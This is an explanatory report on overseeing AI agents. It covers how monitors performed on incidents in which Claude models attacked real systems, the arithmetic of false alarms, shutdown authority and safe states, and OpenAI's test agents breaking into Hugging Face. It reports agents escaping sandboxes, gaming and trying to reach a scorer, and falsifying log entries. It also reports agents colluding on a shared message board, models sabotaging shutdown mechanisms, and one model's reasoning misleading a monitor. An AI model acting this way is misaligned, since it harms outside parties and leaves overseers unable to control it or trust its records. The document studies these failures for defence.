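In September 2026 Anthropic ran several of its safeguards over the records of the three main incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during security exercises. None of them had been active during the incidents.

| Safeguard | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Unreleased research model |
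|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber classifiers**, which block hacking by users of released models | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| **Claude Code's automated check** | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% of actions | Blocked 7% of actions |
| **Offline monitor**, which reads records afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the incident |

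The cyber classifiers did best, but they were responding largely to the subject. They triggered almost as soon as they had processed the instructions, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Anthropic leaves them off during such exercises because they would flag so much legitimate work. They can keep customers from using Claude for an attack, but this result provides little evidence about whether they can distinguish an exercise that has gone wrong from one going to plan.

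Anthropic counts the automated check as successful in two of the three cases. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after being blocked. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. The check did badly on the research model, perhaps because the check had instructions to permit normal activity in such exercises and the record looked like a normal exercise.

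A low catch rate may be enough against a long plan, since every harmful step gives the monitor another chance. If a plan needs ten harmful actions and the monitor independently blocks each with probability 7%, it will interrupt the plan 52% of the time. But a monitor that misses the first step will probably miss the rest for the same reason. And if one command does all the damage, the monitor has only one chance to block it.

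The offline monitor's failure is the most worrying result, because Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitor. When the researchers removed that reasoning and left only the model's actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%. With the research model, the monitor probably succeeded only because the model itself had identified the harm in writing.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a newer monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that it reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents. The result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding because Anthropic built the monitor in response to the same incidents.

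### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The monitor raises about 9.5 real alarms a day and 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Checking a day's alarms takes about 17 hours at a minute each.

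In general, if $p$ is the share of actions that are harmful, $c$ the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it flags, then

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{p\,c}{p\,c+(1-p)\,f}.$$

The formula shows which improvements would help the reviewers.

| Monitor | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
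| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 17 hours |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 17 hours |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% | 1.8 hours |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.001% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% | 20 minutes |

Cutting false alarms tenfold greatly reduces the workload, whereas catching every harmful action barely changes it. This cut is usually made by running a second check on whatever the first one flags. If the second check dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, about 59 alarms a day remain, and one in seven is real. However, nearly one more harmful action a day is missed.

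After its incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of past activity for similar cases. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them. At a minute each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them all, so Anthropic had Claude read them. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious.

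People who see many false alarms also come to expect more of them. With the monitor in the example, a reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99% of the time. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Uber's engineers had their test car wait a second before braking because of false alarms.

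A monitor that raises few alerts is easier for staff to manage, but it can be hard to tell whether there were few problems or the monitor missed them. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, roughly seven a day. Many came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. The monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported, but employees can report only what they notice, so this doesn't show how much both of them missed.

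### Block, pause or record

An alarm that is probably false may still justify a block. Let $q$ be the chance that an alarm is real, $D$ the damage if the action goes ahead and $C$ the cost of blocking a harmless action. Blocking is better than letting the action through when

$$q\,D>(1-q)\,C.$$

With the monitor in the example, $q$ is about 0.94%, so blocking is worthwhile if the possible damage is more than about 105 times the cost of a needless block. If a needless block costs $1 in retrying, the monitor should block anything that could do more than about $105 of damage. If the block ruins an overnight job worth $500, the possible damage has to exceed about $53,000 to justify blocking.

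So the first step is to make blocks easy for the agent to recover from. Claude Code's check wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary commands, which would mean 4,000 wrong blocks a day at a million actions a day. Reviewing those would take people 67 hours, but most only require the agent to try again.

Pausing holds the action until a person decides. It suits cases where a wrong block and a wrong approval would both have serious consequences, but it uses up the overseer's limited attention. If 20 of the day's 1,010 alarms concern irreversible actions, a person can give each ten minutes and finish in under three and a half hours.

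| Response | When it fits | Example | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Block** and let the agent try another way | The possible damage is large compared with the cost of a retry | An agent tries to delete a whole storage volume to fix a login error | Users switch the monitor off, or the agent keeps attempting the same thing |
| **Pause** for a person | The action is irreversible but may well be legitimate | An agent wants to pay a new supplier a large sum | The queue grows, or approvals take only seconds |
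| **Record** for later review | The harm is small and reversible, or shows only as a pattern | An agent declines a meeting | Nobody has opened the records for weeks |

Several blocks in a row are much stronger evidence of a problem than one. If a check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless commands at random, the chance that it blocks any given three in a row is about 1 in 16 million. Wrong blocks aren't entirely random, because a blocked agent often tries something similar, but three in a row is still a sensible point to call a person. Anthropic's limit of 20 blocks in a session leaves room for ordinary errors, since even 1,900 actions would produce only about eight wrong blocks at that rate.

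Some automatic stops can rely on counts instead of assessing each action. Knight could have compared the orders leaving its system with the orders coming in, and the SEC criticised it for having no such control. An overseer can similarly limit how many records an agent deletes per hour or how many strangers it contacts, much like the spending ceilings that would have halted the runaway accounting agent. She can set each limit somewhat above the highest normal figure, so that exceeding it automatically stops the agent. If a limit trips every week, people will probably keep raising it until it no longer protects anything.

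### Do the safeguards share the system's blind spots?

Speed is only one reason to use automatic stops. The 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment tired, but the automated check blocked the same share of dangerous commands throughout. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

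The main objection is that an automated safeguard can share the blind spots of the system it monitors. The offline monitor that missed the Mythos 5 incident was itself a Claude model. Similar training may have contributed to its mistake, but what the monitor read mattered more, since removing the model's reasoning from its input made such a difference. The automated check did not see the research model's reasoning and still blocked only 7% of that model's actions, apparently because it, like the model, took the attack to be part of the exercise.

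Shared blind spots matter because they remove most of the benefit of adding layers. The chance that two safeguards, $A$ and $B$, both miss a harmful action is

$$P(A\text{ misses})\times P(B\text{ misses}\mid A\text{ misses}).$$

If safeguards $A$ and $B$ each miss 10% of cases and their errors are unrelated, 1% of cases get past both. If $B$ misses half of what $A$ misses, 5% get past both, and if they always miss the same cases, the second safeguard adds nothing.

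The experiment suggests that the dangerous commands an automated check misses also tend to look harmless to people. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those (5%), compared with about 15% of the commands it caught. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The layers are therefore independent only if they differ, most importantly in the information they use. At least one safeguard should judge the agent's actions and their results without reading its explanations, and at least one should use evidence from outside the run, such as a log of network traffic. A monitor also needs a correct statement of what the agent is allowed to access. Anthropic now asks outside testers to give their monitors the scope of each exercise.

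The method should also differ. No argument can change a simple count of deletions, but the count will miss a single bad deletion that an AI monitor might recognise. A monitor built on another company's model may make different mistakes, but it will share any mistake caused by a false instruction given to both systems.

The layers must also not share equipment or permissions. Knight's fault caused heavy trading, which made the firm's monitoring screen lag, so it was least accurate when staff most needed it. If an agent can edit its monitor's settings, the monitor is in effect a safeguard only while the agent leaves them alone. Training can also weaken independence, as when a model learned from OpenAI's penalty to hide its cheating. Anthropic says it modified its monitor for training runs to avoid encouraging models to evade it.

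An overseer can measure how independent her layers are by planting harmful actions in a copy of the system and counting those that get past every layer. Suppose the first layer misses 20 of 200 planted actions. If the layers are independent, a second layer that catches 90% of harmful actions should catch about 18 of those 20. If it catches only four, the two layers together miss 16 of the 200, or 8%, rather than the expected 1%.

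Some of the planted actions should be new to the people who maintain the monitors. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's automated check and kept one set of attacks secret. After Anthropic strengthened the check against the other attacks, the check caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Retesting the check only on the known attacks could not have shown whether the improvement carried over to new ones.

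The trial should also include switching each monitor off while the copied agent is working. If the agent carries on as before, a monitor that crashed in live use would look the same as one that had found no problems. The system should block any action that could do serious damage until the monitor responds.

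## Shutting the system down: authority, safe states and restarting

Automatic stops usually halt a single action or run. Sometimes people have to shut down the whole system. Besides installing a stop button, they need to establish who should press it and what condition the system will be in afterwards. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, compares AI agents with machines that people have been stopping for more than a century. For each machine, he asks what people can halt, who may halt it, what evidence justifies a halt, whose knowledge counts, and when the machine may start again, which AI laws barely address.

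### Four kinds of stop

Anyone may stop an escalator, and doing so is usually safe, but people don't always do it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee pressed the stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders of the button, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody pressed the button within about two minutes.

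Stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause an accident, because the running process keeps heat and pressure under control. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order until it reaches a *safe state*, in which the stopped system does no further harm and no process is left dangerously incomplete. Since only trained people can do this, the person who notices a danger may not have the power to act on it. California's rules for oil refineries let any employee recommend a shutdown and give the operator in charge the authority to order one.

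On a railway, stopping one train affects the trains behind it. If a passenger on a modern train pulls the alarm between stations, the brakes stay off and the driver decides whether to carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. This can go wrong if nobody tells the passengers what is happening. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm. It worked, but they saw little or no response, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track.

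| | What people can halt | Who may halt it | What justifies a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Escalator** | The whole machine, at once | Anyone present | A danger that anyone can see |
| **Process plant** | The process, in a fixed order | Qualified operators, regulators, courts | Readings that cross limits set beforehand |
| **Railway** | A train, in coordination with others | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers decide | Signals defined in a rule book |
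| **AI agents** | Only one part at a time | Developer, user and cloud company, each for its own part | Mostly the judgement of the company that runs the agent |

Agents combine the difficulties of the plant and the railway, and they can also work around a halt, which a train cannot.

### Where to halt an agent

A model only produces text. A separate program turns that text into actions, using access keys people have given it. People can therefore stop the model from answering, cut the program's access to a tool, or shut down the server running either one. In principle, they can also withhold the chips or cut the power.

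Each of these halts leaves something running or unfinished. When the model stops answering, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. When one tool becomes unavailable, the program may retry through another. Cutting the power may destroy the logs, and none of these halts can recall an email that has already been sent. To shut down an agent it rents, a company usually has to revoke the agent's keys, stop its program and cancel any jobs it has scheduled.

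Telling the agent to accept a shutdown is a poor substitute for revoking its key, because a revoked key stops working whatever the model writes. Perez cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues with more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even though the researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, made most models more likely to resist. The experiment was built to provoke resistance and used models that are now old. The rate was about 16% in a benchmark with more realistic situations.

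Agents can also obey too readily. In another case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match an agent owner's. The agent then followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator rights. The system should therefore check who is giving an order, but checking takes time in an emergency. A reasonable compromise is to let any employee pause the agent, but let only a few verified people delete its files, change its permissions or restart it. This works if a pause does little harm, which depends on the safe state the agent enters when paused.

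### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also studied what happens in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each independently classified 1,400 incidents using definitions that Perez had fixed beforehand. He set aside 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

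Nothing stopped the system in 972 of those cases, about 80%. Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers carried out most of the 241 stops, and only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system. In 340 of the 972 cases, someone had a stop available and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but some element was missing.

| Type of case | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
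|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 |
| Harm from information | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| **All 632 cases** | **506** | **126** |
| *Agents and other autonomous systems, included above* | *5* | *30* |

For most harms, someone had the means to stop the system, but nobody had the legal power to make them do so. For physical harms and autonomous systems, there was usually no means of stopping the system at all.

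The database records things that went wrong, and a stop that prevents harm rarely gets reported, so the 80% figure does not show how often people fail to stop dangerous AI in general. It is also hard to say what counts as a stop. Perez's rules exclude a withdrawal after the harm is complete, so he does not count a shopping mall that docked its security robots days after one hit a child. Yet he counts Uber's suspension of its test programme, which also came after the harm, a fatal crash in Tempe.

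The split between legal and technical gaps is less certain still. The two models' labels for what had stopped a system matched in about 80% of incidents, but their labels for whether a stop had been feasible matched in only about 60%. Perez also classified deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by rule, reasoning that the main thing missing was a duty to remove them. If he had classified just the 78 disputed cases he settled by this rule as technical, the legal share would have fallen from 80% to 68%.

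The figures for autonomous systems come from only 35 cases. Of the 30 that lacked technical means, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and six involved software agents. The study is therefore weak evidence about office agents, though the PocketOS deletion fits the pattern, since nobody there could interrupt a command that took nine seconds.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that a human overseer can halt the systems "in a safe state". It does not define a safe state, and public authorities may not use the stop function themselves. A company using such a system must suspend its use if the company has reason to think that even correct use presents a risk.

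These duties do not apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. Many agents may never fall under them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk but does not class one that writes and deploys code that way. The technical standard meant to spell out Article 14 was still a confidential draft in early 2026.

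Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding duties or powers to stop an AI system in only seven. The seven come from the EU, California, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and only three of them apply to a system that is already running. In South Korea, for instance, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. None of the 40 specifies who may approve a restart, or on what evidence.

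The count leaves out laws about particular activities, so it understates governments' power over some AI systems. In 2023, California used its vehicle rules to suspend the permits of the driverless taxi company Cruise after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. No similar regulator oversees AI agents that manage invoices.

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House on July 23, 2026. The bill would require developers above certain levels of computing power and revenue to be able to stop a model from producing output, end a customer's access, suspend a pattern of use and shut the system down. After a defined type of incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures, and the developer would have to preserve the model and its activity data. The developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the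 meantime.

The House referred the bill to a subcommittee, and Congress had not passed it by early October. The bill would give a public authority power over a running system, which no American AI law now does. But Perez points out that the authority could issue an order only after an incident, and that the bill sets no time limit on a shutdown and no conditions for restarting.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

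The US government forced one major AI shutdown in 2026, using export controls. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the same model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5 but with filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

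The order covered only some users, but the stop affected all of them because the company had never built a way to stop the system for only some. An overseer can have the same problem if all her agents share one key, since she can't revoke it for the faulty agent alone.

The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. The government pointed to a way to bypass the filters but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process with a technical basis. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't judge whether the order was justified.

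Restoring access went better. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the bypass, the government checked it, and Fable 5 came back in stages until it was available worldwide again on July 1.

When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, it set no date for the aircraft's return. In November 2020 it lifted the ban and listed the corrections each plane needed before it could fly again. Tying a restart to proof of repair puts less pressure on the people doing the repair than a deadline would.

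### Stopping halfway through a data migration

Withdrawing a chatbot is disruptive, but it leaves little work unfinished because most of the chatbot's answers are complete in themselves. An agent that loses its model partway through a job can leave the work unfinished and in disorder.

Suppose an agent is moving 60,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. It copies each record and then deletes the original. The company's website keeps using the old database until the move is finished. The agent has scheduled a job to delete the old database at midnight, when it should be empty. In the afternoon somebody notices a fault and stops the agent after 24,000 records. The website can no longer find those 24,000 customers. Stopping the agent does not cancel the midnight job, which deletes the company's only records of the other 36,000.

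The agent could instead copy everything, check the copy, switch the website over in a single step and keep the old database for 30 days. If someone halts the agent during the copying, the old database is still complete and in use. This method needs extra storage, and the agent must recopy any records that customers change before the switch. Nobody can add these protections after pressing the stop button, because by then an agent working without them will have already deleted original records.

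A halt can also be immediate or controlled, and safety standards for machinery make the same distinction. If the agent copies records in batches of 500, a controlled stop lets it finish the current batch and log which batches are complete. If each batch takes 50 seconds, this can delay the halt by up to 50 seconds. The delay makes sense if the agent is only slow or over budget, but not if it is corrupting records. The overseer needs both kinds of stop, and a controlled stop should become immediate if the agent is still running after, say, two minutes.

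A safe state must also last. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. The locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Someone who stops an agent should similarly check what it was keeping running, such as a temporary copy of a service that customers are using.

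Restarting also carries risks. If the company resumes the migration after two days and 300 of the customers already copied have changed their addresses, an agent that continues from its old list will leave the new system with 300 outdated addresses. Before anyone restarts the agent, a named person, preferably not the one whose deadline has slipped, should confirm that the team has found and fixed the fault, that the fix works on a copy, and that the two databases agree.

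### An agent that could not stop itself

Sometimes the agent is the first to notice that it should stop. Before the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a stranger's machine, it had accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task. The command for giving up failed, which Anthropic attributes to a misconfiguration in the software running the test.

The model looked for another permitted route to its target, found none and began to explore. It reached an outside party's machine, found a password in a file and used it to gain administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed the system's settings to make access easier and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model reached its text limit.

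Anthropic is less worried by this case than by its other three incidents, largely because the model tried to stop. That is fair, but the broken command only partly explains the model's behaviour. Anthropic found no doubts in the model's written reasoning about whether it was allowed to attack these machines. The model could also have done nothing until its allowance ran out.

Still, a working exit would probably have prevented the attack, and a command is much easier to repair than a model's judgement. Whoever sets up an agent should give it a way to end the task, leave its work in a safe state and alert a person. The exit also needs a backup. In 1898 the Metropolitan Railway in London told drivers to treat silence as a danger signal if a warning charge exploded on the track and no further signal followed. Likewise, the software running an agent can end the run whenever the exit command fails.

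### Who calls a stop in a team of agents

When several agents share a job, each may leave a problem to the others. Psychologists have studied this *diffusion of responsibility* in human bystanders since the 1960s, and it may partly explain why so many riders walked past the man at Davis station. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), by Srinivasan and colleagues, finds the same thing in teams of AI agents working on software and consulting tasks. The teams could act less safely than a single agent, even though developers had trained each member to behave well. Much of the gap arose because agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems.

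Naming one agent as safety lead reliably helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help. The chats probably did little because more discussion does not make any particular agent responsible for acting on a warning.

The study is about how carefully teams work, so it does not show that a safety lead would halt the work in time. A lead built on the same model as the rest of the team may also share their mistakes. The lead should therefore be able to pause every agent and contact a person directly, and that person should be able to pause the team without the lead's help.

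### A drill for the shutdown

The earlier drill with wrong invoices measured how quickly staff could stop an agent. A shutdown drill also tests what state the halt leaves the work in and whether anyone can restart it. The person running the drill can take the following steps on a copy of the migration.

- Have an employee who does not manage the agent raise the alarm while the usual manager is unreachable, and see whether anyone feels entitled to act.
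- Send a forged order under the manager's display name, telling the agent to stop and delete its logs. A needless pause is acceptable, but the logs must survive.
- Make the task impossible and check that the agent's own exit works. Then disable the exit and check that the run ends anyway.
- Revoke the keys, stop the program and cancel the scheduled jobs, then watch overnight for anything that still happens.
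- Ask staff to do the essential part of the work by hand while the agent is off, since people lose skills they no longer use.
- Give the logs to the person who must approve the restart, and ask which records the agent has moved. If she can't tell, the agent should stay off until someone has compared the databases.

The timing of the halt matters a great deal. Suppose the migration is unsafe to interrupt during just 2% of its running time. Thirty drills that each stop it at a random moment have a 55% chance of missing that period ($0.98^{30}\approx0.55$), and a 95% chance of hitting it would require 149 drills. It takes much less work to read through the plan and stop the copy just before, during and just after each step that deletes something or changes which database the website uses.

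## Investigating an incident: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

Stopping a system ends the harm, but someone still has to find out what the system did, why, and whether it has done the same thing elsewhere. The most fully documented example is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On August 26 OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. The same day, two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

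### What the agents had to do and what they pursued

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task describes a weakness in a program, which the agent must use to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

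The agents shared one service, a store they installed software from, and some of them found that they could leave each other notes there. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board in July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags from public information, without using the weaknesses.

The agents' instructions said that this would not count, and the ExploitGym paper describes a scorer that checks how an agent obtained its flag. So the agents looked for dishonest ways to pass that check. They tried to swap the target programs for easier ones and to falsify the records of their actions. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, largely hoping to learn how the scorer worked. They got in through flaws in OpenAI's shared systems and in outside systems.

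OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so any agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents did all this for "no improvement on evaluation score". If the agents had known how the scorer worked, they might never have attacked anyone, but OpenAI would have recorded successes on tasks its models could not do.

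### Two timelines

| 2026 | The agents | The companies |
|---|---|---|
| **May 12** | One leaves a note asking others for a missing file | |
| **Late May** | Some reach the internet through the shared store | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access |
| **June 26–27** | Some gain administrator rights over the store | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to the message board, but they advise that the test need not stop |
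| **July 4–7** | Their heavy use makes the store fail | OpenAI treats this as a security fault, rebuilds the store and resumes testing |
| **July 8** | They regain internet access and set up a new message board | |
| **July 11–12** | They run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers and gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers in under 13 hours | |
| **July 13** | They lose access to Hugging Face and turn back to OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face shuts them out |
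| **July 16–17** | | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion, and OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its data is affected |
| **July 19** | They gain full control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| **July 20–21** | | OpenAI makes the connection, tells Hugging Face and then tells the public |

The alert at OpenAI came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, nearly eight days after the first command ran on Hugging Face's servers. By then Hugging Face had already found the intrusion itself. Staff did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37, and in the five and a half hours after the alert the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

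People at OpenAI had noticed the message board twice before the July outage, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know about it or understand its importance. They therefore repaired the store by removing a shared credential and blocking the route to administrator rights. These repairs were sensible, but the agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt store came online. The rebuild deleted the messages, but the research model had been in training while the first message board existed and kept what it had learned.

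### Why the agents kept going

ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Some of the unsolved tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. But Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate from ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into by the intended route, which is more than the share of tasks left unsolved. One possible explanation is that models obtained the flags for some of these tasks by other means, since OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag.

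The agents had no accepted way to give up, and they rarely did. The longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to end up on the message board. This is only a correlation, but it fits Anthropic's finding that its research model gave up sooner when researchers offered it a way to stop without penalty.

Training had also rewarded agents for getting around obstacles. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular update time on a website that offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine it was working on, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during training, but the overall rate stayed about level, so monitoring that rate alone would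 not have shown the increase.

The message board made all this worse by sharing each agent's discoveries with every other agent. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the board, but of the 533 already established on it when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it. Many recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code until a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation. A few refused to take part.

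No agent is known to have alerted a person. In about 1,300 transcripts, the outside investigators found at most six agents that considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. Giving agents a simple command for reporting problems would at least remove the second obstacle.

### How the two reports differ

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
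| **Period** | April to July, including training | June 26 to July 13, with nearly all the evidence from July 7 onwards |
| **Subject** | The intrusion, its causes and the planned repairs | Seven agreed questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour and reasoning |
| **Access** | Its own systems, training records and staff | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, the July message board and conversations with nine researchers |
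| **Main limits** | The company was judging its own conduct | OpenAI could remove non-public information, and AI did most of the reading |
| **Left open** | Why early warnings did not lead to a stronger response | How training produced the behaviour and whether it was part of a wider pattern |

The outside investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The day after their report was published, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) called the new details "scary" and the limits of the investigation "terrifying". The complaint about the limits is fair with regard to OpenAI's response. Other companies could learn a lot from knowing why staff let the test continue on June 27, and the only people who have examined that decision work for OpenAI or were hired by it.

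The reports also differ on motive. OpenAI says the agents' search for solutions online was a primary driver of the attack. The outside investigators had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled about 60% as mainly wanting to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they found the two motives hard to separate. The difference still matters for prevention, because hiding the answers would not deter an agent that already has the answer and wants to know how to get it accepted.

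The two reports conflict more seriously over the accuracy of the records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to falsify an agent's actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 (about 7%) of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, where agents had made a command's result look different from what really happened. The two reports may be describing different logs. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so neither report resolves the conflict.

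The falsified entries the investigators found were all small, obvious tests. Setting up the deception also left traces in the transcripts, so the investigators would probably have noticed large-scale falsification. But they could not rule out subtler cases.

### Preserve the records and check that they are complete

An investigator should copy the logs, files and permissions before anyone repairs the system. OpenAI preserved the store's contents when it took the store offline on July 5. But its copy of the July message board dates from July 20, a day after agents gained control of the cluster that ran the store. The outside investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the board, but they couldn't rule it out.

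Other evidence was missing for ordinary reasons. Some of the agents' virtual machines reset during the test, which wiped parts of the transcripts. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. These estimates were usually within a minute, but the worst one they checked was about nine hours off. Logs are much more useful if the system timestamps each action and stores the record where the agent can't change it.

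Investigators can check for missing evidence by tracing a random sample of activity back to the records they hold. In this case, OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their second visit, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but they could trace only three of those to an agent in the transcripts they had. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, and assembled a much larger set.

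With the larger set, the investigators could match 99 of 100 random messages to an agent. They discovered only then that agents had successfully falsified entries, something an earlier search for deception had missed. If they had relied on the first collection, they would have been wrong about one of the most important facts of the incident.

The same check works in an office. If an agent has tidied a shared drive, the manager can compare the drive with a backup, pick 20 changed files at random and look for each change in the agent's log. If she finds only 15 of the changes there, she shouldn't rely on the log to find out what else happened.

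### Search beyond the known cases

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began looking for similar incidents in its own records and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. It searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. On July 30 it disclosed three incidents, the earliest from April.

That search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had failed to abandon its task. Reading the first 141,000 transcripts more carefully could not have revealed it, because the mistake was in choosing which transcripts to read.

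Anthropic avoided this mistake in its wider search of 481 million transcripts. It looked for traces of internet use, such as public web addresses, instead of relying on staff to know which tests had internet access. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious.

This is good evidence that such incidents were rare, but it doesn't rule out others. A search that finds all four known cases may still miss about half of all cases (at 95% confidence), and Anthropic designed this one after learning what the four looked like. Reading a sample of the 472 million transcripts that showed no such traces wouldn't rule out other incidents either. If staff read 3,000 of them and found nothing, up to about one in 1,000 could still contain an incident, which would be 472,000 transcripts. A more informative test would be to plant varied, invented incidents among the records and count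 how many the search finds.

### Test explanations by experiment

The research model's reasoning is the main evidence for why it attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic had to withdraw its first explanation of the Claude incidents because that explanation relied on Claude's stated beliefs. Answers to follow-up questions are no more reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

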